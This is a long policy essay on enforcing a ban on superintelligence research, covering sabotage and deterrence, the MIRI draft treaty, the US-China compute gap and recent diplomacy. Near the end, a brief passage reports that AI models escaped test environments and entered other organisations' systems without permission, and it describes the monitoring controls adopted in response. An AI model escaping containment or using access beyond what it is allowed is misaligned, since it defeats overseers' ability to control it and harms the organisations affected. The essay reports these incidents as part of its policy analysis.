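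Developers whose training run was corrupted could restore the last good copy of the model. If malicious software attacked their hardware, they could turn off the power before the software reached every site. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. Attacking the electricity supply might not work quickly either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American officials might shut down a dangerous AI at home, found that backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connections.

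Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the Trump administration said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering an attack on American data centres would have to take that seriously.

Armed attack is the most severe response, but the precedents are again poor guides to dealing with a great power, because the countries attacked had no nuclear weapons. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. In June 2025 Israel struck many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. In his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can resist threats over sufficiently important matters by raising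 the risk of nuclear war or even using a few weapons. A government that had broken a treaty to build superintelligence would probably consider the project important enough to do this.

If Fearon is also right that AI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, a failure to punish cheating would be less disastrous for the states that complied. But their nuclear weapons would not help them if the violator lost control of its superintelligence.

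### The enforcement clauses of the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, enforcement begins with a complaints procedure. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

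These procedures are weakest against the United States and China, the Council's two initial members. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could probably also veto a finding that it had broken the rules.

Article XII gets around that problem by letting any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project take Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The party doesn't have to wait for the Council, which reviews the action afterwards. Except in emergencies, the party should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publicly explain its purpose and what would end it. The draft forbids using the action as a pretext for seizing territory or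 changing a government.

Scher and colleagues spell this out because they consider the deterrence regime "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They base the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. Lawyers have long disagreed about pre-emptive self-defence, and training a model is further from an armed attack than massing troops on a border. Under the draft, the other parties also promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations or to retaliate against them. A great power under missile attack seems very unlikely to keep that promise.

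A state that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under international supervision. Even after it leaves, other countries may attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. These terms are much stricter than ordinary withdrawal clauses, but a country that wanted to leave in order to race would have little reason to obey them.

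Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the violator chose to escalate. They think force would rarely be necessary if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made clear they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Few leaders would want to test such a coalition. But the argument works best against a country outside the coalition, because if China or the United States broke the ban, the coalition would lose one of its strongest members and face it as an enemy.

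### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage with or without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and say it may soon exist between the great powers anyway. They say they are not advocating attacks, just as people who analysed nuclear deterrence were not advocating nuclear war.

The argument has four main premises. A state that gained sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them. Rivals would rather risk a conflict than accept either outcome. They can also disable a frontier project, because it depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies whose security is often poor. If every government understands this, each will expect rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for dominance and will hold back.

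Sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the target a chance to back down. Governments would also discuss which activities they considered intolerable, let one another check some of their work, and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

MAIM's name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers keep their weapons but refrain from attacking because the victim could still destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, a state would instead act before a rival had finished building its AI system. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and doubt that AI sabotage meets them.

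| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| An attack crosses an unmistakable line | AI improves gradually, so it is unclear when to act |
| Governments can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, and outsiders may misjudge a model's abilities |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves |
| Weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether the means of responding would survive |
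| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Developers could rebuild or move the work |
| Weapons are very unlikely to launch themselves | Developers could lose control of an advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the threat | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging a plan for prevention by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it, and the saboteur need not survive a first strike. They are right, which greatly weakens the points in the third and fourth rows. But someone planning a preventive attack needs to know when to act, and an attack that fails leaves the project running.

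### Where is the line, and who can see it?

The main red line proposed for MAIM is what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Companies are automating research bit by bit, so there may be no single moment when a rival can say the line has been crossed. Strategists call this salami slicing. A developer may also cross the line without intending to, because a model trained to program better will probably also be better at AI research.

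Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons after a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested how bad the attack would have to be. Governments could also clarify their limits in regular talks. The comparison with cyberattacks only partly works, because everyone would notice a power grid shutdown, whereas the automation of research inside a company might look much the same from month to month.

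Arnold mainly worries that governments would misread the evidence. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake. It might also miss a new algorithm that mattered more than any number of chips. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though they were already watching China's AI industry. Arnold also fears that each side might strike early because it expected the other to do so. It would also be hard to tell whether a government was spying on a project to check on it or to copy it.

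Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but blame them on the race itself. They think that without agreed limits, states would have the same fears and fewer ways to calm them. Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. This is a good argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but it does less to show that MAIM would be stable.

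Abecassis also worries that the case for MAIM is circular. Its supporters say the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections. But a government cannot credibly threaten to act when a rival crosses a line if it cannot detect the crossing, and it would need inspections to detect it. It could threaten other targets to get the inspections, but that would look like blackmail.

Enforcement is harder when projects are hidden or dispersed. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined military might put data centres underground or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money that the state could have spent on research. Their answer fits today's largest projects best and would weaken if training came to need fewer chips.

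### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND object that the threat of sabotage may give a state little incentive to stop its project. The state loses the project whether it gives it up in response to the threat or carries on until its rivals sabotage it.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this makes the task. Suppose a project costs k, success is worth G, and sabotage works with probability q. If a sabotaged state loses only what it spent, trying does not pay when

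q ≥ 1 − k/G.

To deter an attempt, sabotage must work at least 90 per cent of the time if success is worth ten times the cost, and at least 98 per cent of the time if it is worth fifty times the cost. The evidence from Stuxnet and the war games gives no reason to expect sabotage to be that reliable.

Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to threaten punishment beyond the project, such as attacks on other parts of the economy, which would make escalation more likely. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. China might also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests in his paper for Kreps and colleagues that it could let the United States reach artificial general intelligence first and then try to make better use of it.

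Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence could be useful even if it didn't stop every project. It could steer a state away from the riskiest methods and slow it down, and a state that pressed on would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that a state expecting such a strong response would continue whatever the consequences. Slowing a rival helps in a race, but a research ban requires the rival to stop.

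The threat might also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a deterrence regime would probably be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving, and that it would fail if important decision-makers did not already believe in it. It adds that several years of such rivalry might favour AI systems built to serve one side and police the other, which could make them more likely to seek power. But it finds that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

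### Support for a treaty, or a substitute?

The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, because each power would watch the others and decide for itself when to attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to develop into a system with shared rules and verification. They think that wary governments will not accept a halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage gives those governments a reason to negotiate.

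The MIRI draft also relies on sabotage and armed force as a last resort, but it sets the red lines much earlier. Abecassis recommends acting when chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centres, well before anyone has a model that can automate research. Inspectors could more easily see when those lines were crossed, and governments would have longer to respond, but governments would also have to give up much more AI progress.

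The two approaches also treat theft differently. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft may restore the balance of power, but under a research ban it would leave both with a forbidden model.

Other researchers want to rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose discouraging attacks by making the AI industry better able to withstand them, while letting American progress continue.

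Resilience can help or harm a ban, depending on what it protects. Data centres that can survive sabotage make preventive war less tempting, but they also make a violator harder to stop. Protecting nuclear forces avoids this drawback. Fearon thinks states can make their ability to strike back more robust, which would reduce what a rival could gain from a breakout even if the rival went unpunished.

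## How does the American lead affect the bargain?

The United States leads China in frontier AI. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, but the gap in computing power is very large. A ban would freeze at least some of these differences, so each government's view of a ban depends partly on where it stands now and where it expects to be in a few years.

### Models

The smallest estimates of the American lead come from public test scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

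The measured size of the American lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but on the tests DeepSeek had chosen the gap appeared to be about two months. In one mathematics contest the model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of moving software between programming languages, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can't prepare for an unpublished test, and a test on which every model scores close to 100 per cent can't show much of a gap. This is a reason to be wary of percentages like the one in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap has shrunk to about 3 per cent.

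The American lead looked larger in hacking, the military use that depends most on general models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested an earlier Moonshot model on 41 software flaws. The model never gained the ability to run arbitrary programs on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Moonshot has since released a stronger model. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

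### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to compare one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power capacity from its rooftop cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The width of that range shows how roughly an outsider can measure even a site that nobody is hiding. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger.

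China is also far behind in making chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

| Measure | United States | China | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
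| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Leading chip designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |
| The two data centres compared by Epoch AI | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 14 to 1 |
| All data-centre capacity, including ordinary computing | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | 2 to 1 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and the last from Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. The last ratio is the smallest because it counts buildings full of ordinary servers. It also reflects China's strength in building power stations. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast expansion of Chinese electricity generation that could help narrow the gap in AI. The extra electricity is not much use for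 AI without chips, but it would matter a great deal if China solved its chip problem.

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that this will give them access to the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. If that is right, they rent more computing power abroad than Huawei makes in a year.

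Russia has little frontier research to lose and would benefit if a halt stopped the United States and China from pulling further ahead. But the halt would also leave Russia dependent on models and chips that other countries control.

### What each side would be giving up

A halt would require the United States to abandon a race it expects to win and China to accept second place, perhaps for decades. Their objections seem opposed, and no agreement could satisfy both countries unless they faced a shared danger.

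Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to either power and losing it is worth −10. A halt leaves the United States slightly ahead, which is worth 2 to the United States and −2 to China. If racing carries no other risk, the United States should accept a halt only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 60 per cent, and China only if it thinks its own chance is below 40 per cent. If they agree about the odds, a halt cannot benefit both.

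If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the race ends in a disaster worth −100 to both, the United States should accept a halt if it puts its chance of winning below about 87 per cent, and China if it puts its own below about 66 per cent. That leaves plenty of room for a deal. The numbers are made up, but they show that the follower, which has the worse odds, may have more reason than the leader to want a halt. They also show how optimism could prevent one. If American leaders put their chance of winning at 90 per cent and Chinese leaders put theirs at 70 per cent, at least one side would be wrong, but both would race.

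An equal limit on training would leave the United States with its advantage in chips. Most of that advantage would be useless for training while the treaty lasted, because Horinger alone could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours at full speed. But if the treaty collapsed, Colossus 2 could complete a previously forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days, while Horinger would need nearly five months. China therefore has reason to ask for limits on the number of chips as well as on their use, and the United States has reason to refuse.

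### Why promises fail when power is shifting

James Fearon, the sceptic about disarming strikes, had earlier examined in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight when both would do better to settle. One reason is what he calls a commitment problem. A state that expects to become stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise.

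A simple example shows how this can lead to war. Two states dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and war would cost each side 10, so fighting is worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker. Both would prefer a permanent split, with 65 for the stronger state and 35 for the weaker, to war.

But if the weaker state is growing and will soon have a 60 per cent chance of winning, fighting will then be worth 50 to it, so it will no longer settle for 35. The state that is stronger now can foresee getting at most 50 later, so it does better to fight today for 60. If the future matters much more than the present, war follows whenever the expected shift in the odds is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, which are equivalent to 20 percentage points in this example.

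Fearon also considers concessions that change who is stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory, including some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared that giving up strategic ground would make later demands harder to resist. The Soviets invaded and took more than they had asked for. Giving up a lead in AI would be a concession of this kind, because the lead would help Washington enforce any later bargain.

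American leaders might worry that a long halt would erode their lead. The MIRI draft would let monitored factories keep making existing kinds of chip, so China could gradually build up its stock until the American advantage had mostly gone. If the treaty then broke down, the United States would restart the race from a weaker position than it held before the halt. Even a sincere promise from Beijing to stay in the treaty would not remove this worry.

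Without a ban, China has to worry about the United States gaining a decisive lead, because any earlier American promise to leave China alone would then depend on American goodwill. A working ban could help by preventing that shift in power. This is perhaps the best argument for China to agree to one early.

The American lead is shrinking by some measures and may be growing by others, which makes a bargain even harder to reach. Chinese models have come closer to American ones on some tests during 2026, while Huawei's share of chip production may fall. A Chinese official looking at the models and an American official looking at the chips could both conclude that waiting will improve their bargaining position.

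### Are strategic arms treaties made only between equals?

Some people argue that China will not accept serious limits on AI until it has caught up. Nuclear history gives them some support. The Baruch Plan failed while only the United States had the bomb, and the superpowers signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity. China has made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In 2020 Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join talks with the United States and Russia if the Americans first cut their much larger arsenal to China's level.

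Even the 1972 agreement set unequal limits. It allowed the Soviets about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the Americans 1,054, because the Americans had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Each side could tell itself that the overall balance was fair.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better test, because it openly gave one great power a lower rank. It capped the total weight of battleships in a ratio of five for the United States, five for Britain and three for Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The United States also gave up a race it could have won, since its shipbuilding programme would have produced the world's strongest battle fleet. But Congress did not want to pay for the programme, and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap thirty ships built or under construction.

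Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American total and got 60. Tokyo accepted because an unrestricted race against American shipyards would have left it further behind. In return, the United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. With fewer bases nearby, a larger American fleet was less of a threat to Japan. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators and knew that Japan would settle for the lower ratio.

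The bargain did not last. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and a 1930 treaty that extended limits to smaller warships enraged them. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had backed it. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then demanded equality, which the other powers refused. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even more unequal, and it has lasted much longer. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967, and forbids everyone else to acquire one. In return, it promises the others help with civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, though many complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. India stayed out and called the treaty discriminatory. China made the same complaint for years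 before joining in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

Unequal powers can make treaties, but inequality is still an obstacle. A weaker power may accept a lower rank if the alternative is worse and it gets something in return, though great powers are much less willing than small ones to stay at that rank. The Washington Naval Treaty's limits held for less than fifteen years, and a research ban might need to last for several decades. Unlike the naval treaty, a ban could apply the same rule to everyone, which would help because Chinese leaders would not have to defend an officially lower limit at home.

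### Chip controls as leverage

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but it has since relaxed some of the rules. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a worldwide licensing system it had inherited, and it has at times let Nvidia sell China less powerful chips.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, with a threshold equal to about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to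 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

Supporters of export controls want to preserve the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Some supporters also see the lead as a way to get an agreement. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. Dario Amodei,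 the head of Anthropic, similarly argued in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should use their control of chips to gain an advantage so large that their rivals would do better to stop competing and accept a share of the benefits.

Neither plan proposes a research ban. In both, the leader continues and the follower gives up, so the bargain looks more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with China in the role of the states without nuclear weapons. Fearon's commitment problem also applies fully, because China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that had just become strong enough to ignore it.

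### Chip controls as provocation

Critics say the controls make China less cooperative and more self-sufficient. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that trying to hold China back deepens mistrust and hinders cooperation on shared dangers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said they had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but some evidence supports his basic claim. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after official Nvidia exports paused.

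The controls still affect China, though. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Chinese companies had adapted by using their chips more efficiently, but that relying on Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. It also noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had linked renewed Nvidia sales to Chinese shipments of vital industrial materials. The United States can evidently win concessions from Beijing by selling it chips, and Beijing can apply pressure of its own, but that exchange concerned trade, not stopping AI research.

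Export controls on chips have already made a future inspector's job harder by creating a black market. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. People who bought these chips illegally have good reason to keep them off any register, and their government might not want to admit how many there are.

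Self-sufficiency could also make the chips harder to trace. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so foreign suppliers knew something about how many Huawei could make. As Huawei uses up its foreign parts, outsiders will lose that information.

Two things partly offset this. China would have fewer chips in total than if it could buy freely from Nvidia. Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work, so a secret site full of them would be easier to spot from its cooling equipment than an equally powerful site full of Nvidia H100s. Horinger draws about 2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure for an H100.

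The new rule on remote access involves a similar trade-off. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the owner can cut off its access, and Malaysia might let outsiders inspect the hardware. Blocking the rental slows Chinese research now, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to find chips at home or on the black market, where no outside owner could cut it off.

If American controls on chip exports work, China may become more willing to halt AI research, because its chance of winning the race falls. But Washington will become less willing, because its own chance rises, and this is the larger difficulty for a ban. The controls would help bring about a ban only if American leaders decided to trade away the advantage they had gained. They could, for instance, offer to sell China chips for running existing models in return for inspections, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty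 offered civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

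## What have the United States, China and Russia said and agreed?

None of the three governments has publicly offered to limit research into more capable AI. They have issued joint statements, opened talks and voted on UN resolutions, but these mostly concern how people should use AI, and hardly any are binding.

The closest thing to a binding international rule is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China and Russia have not signed. Even a country that ratified it could keep competing in military AI, because the convention exempts national defence and most research on systems not yet in use.

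The rest of the record is weaker. It includes voluntary pledges by companies, remarks to reporters, and political commitments, which a government can drop without breaking any law.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

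The Lima statement did not require the United States or China to give up any weapon or research project that they wanted, and it provided for no inspections. Russia was not a party to it. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president in January 2025.

### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a new rule. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

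The United States argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that precise ones could reduce civilian deaths. In 2023 it joined several allies in proposing draft articles that would mainly ban weapons that already cannot be used lawfully. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It has opposed both a treaty and a moratorium, and it objects to moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the consensus rule lets it block an agreement.

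China sounds more favourable to a ban, but it defines the weapons it considers "unacceptable" very narrowly. In 2018 its delegation supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its later papers call a weapon unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately and can learn to do more than its makers expected. A weapon must meet all five conditions, so a drone with an off switch would be legal.

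The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but these are not binding. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce voluntary statements. The table shows how the three powers responded.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
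| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | Not invited |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Did not endorse |

The 2023 resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2025 resolution urged CCW members to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with the aim of negotiating it. The CCW's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, where any of the three powers could prevent treaty negotiations from starting.

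At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 governments present signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. Serving ministers have rarely put the argument about military rivalry so directly.

These refusals do not show how the same governments would respond to a research ban. Autonomous drones already work, armies depend on them, and they need little frontier AI, so a government could reject limits on drones and still fear superintelligence. But two of the three powers declined to sign the latest REAIM statement, even though these statements were voluntary, had no inspectors, and required about as little of governments as any arms agreement could.

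### From Beijing to Washington

The current talks between the United States and China began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meetings could start within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, Quartz (2026) reported. Both governments can pursue that aim without slowing their own research.

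The start slipped to September. Quartz reported that China wanted technical rather than political discussions and needed time to decide which ministries should send officials. Meanwhile, both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

In September, before governments had acted, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown in AI development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the proposal. A lasting slowdown would need governments to take part, because American companies cannot make commitments for their Chinese competitors or open military data centres to foreign inspectors.

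US and Chinese officials met in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The talks took place alongside trade negotiations, and Bessent, who had been running those negotiations, focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

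After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments published separate accounts, which both appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council announced the same two things but called them the AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and said the next exchange would take place in November.

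The White House said the United States and China had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but the term did not appear in Beijing's text. Neither government had agreed to discuss superintelligence as the campaigners define it.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. That would address one of the fears about misread signals that critics of deterrence by sabotage raise. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

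Beyond that, the summit changed little. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged. Three days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

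### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems.
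2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord followed several incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents.

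The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord allows that Congress or regulators might one day turn its measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

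None of these four layers limits how capable a model may become. They might still help a future treaty a little, because companies would get used to outside auditors and keep better records of their training runs. But no Chinese company signed, and the auditors answer to each company's board, so a Chinese official would learn nothing from them.

A week after the summit set up a dialogue on AI risks, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported on 2 October (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The two positions are compatible only if the dialogue is for exchanging information and not for agreeing on limits. The modest wording of both governments' announcements fits that reading.

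### Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin were all in Shenzhen on 19 November for a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". Either wording would exclude a research ban, but the Turkish one is aimed at international rules, while IANS's would also rule out strict domestic ones.

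Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to deal with AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also called AI an engine of growth and encouraged other Asia-Pacific economies to use it to upgrade their industries.

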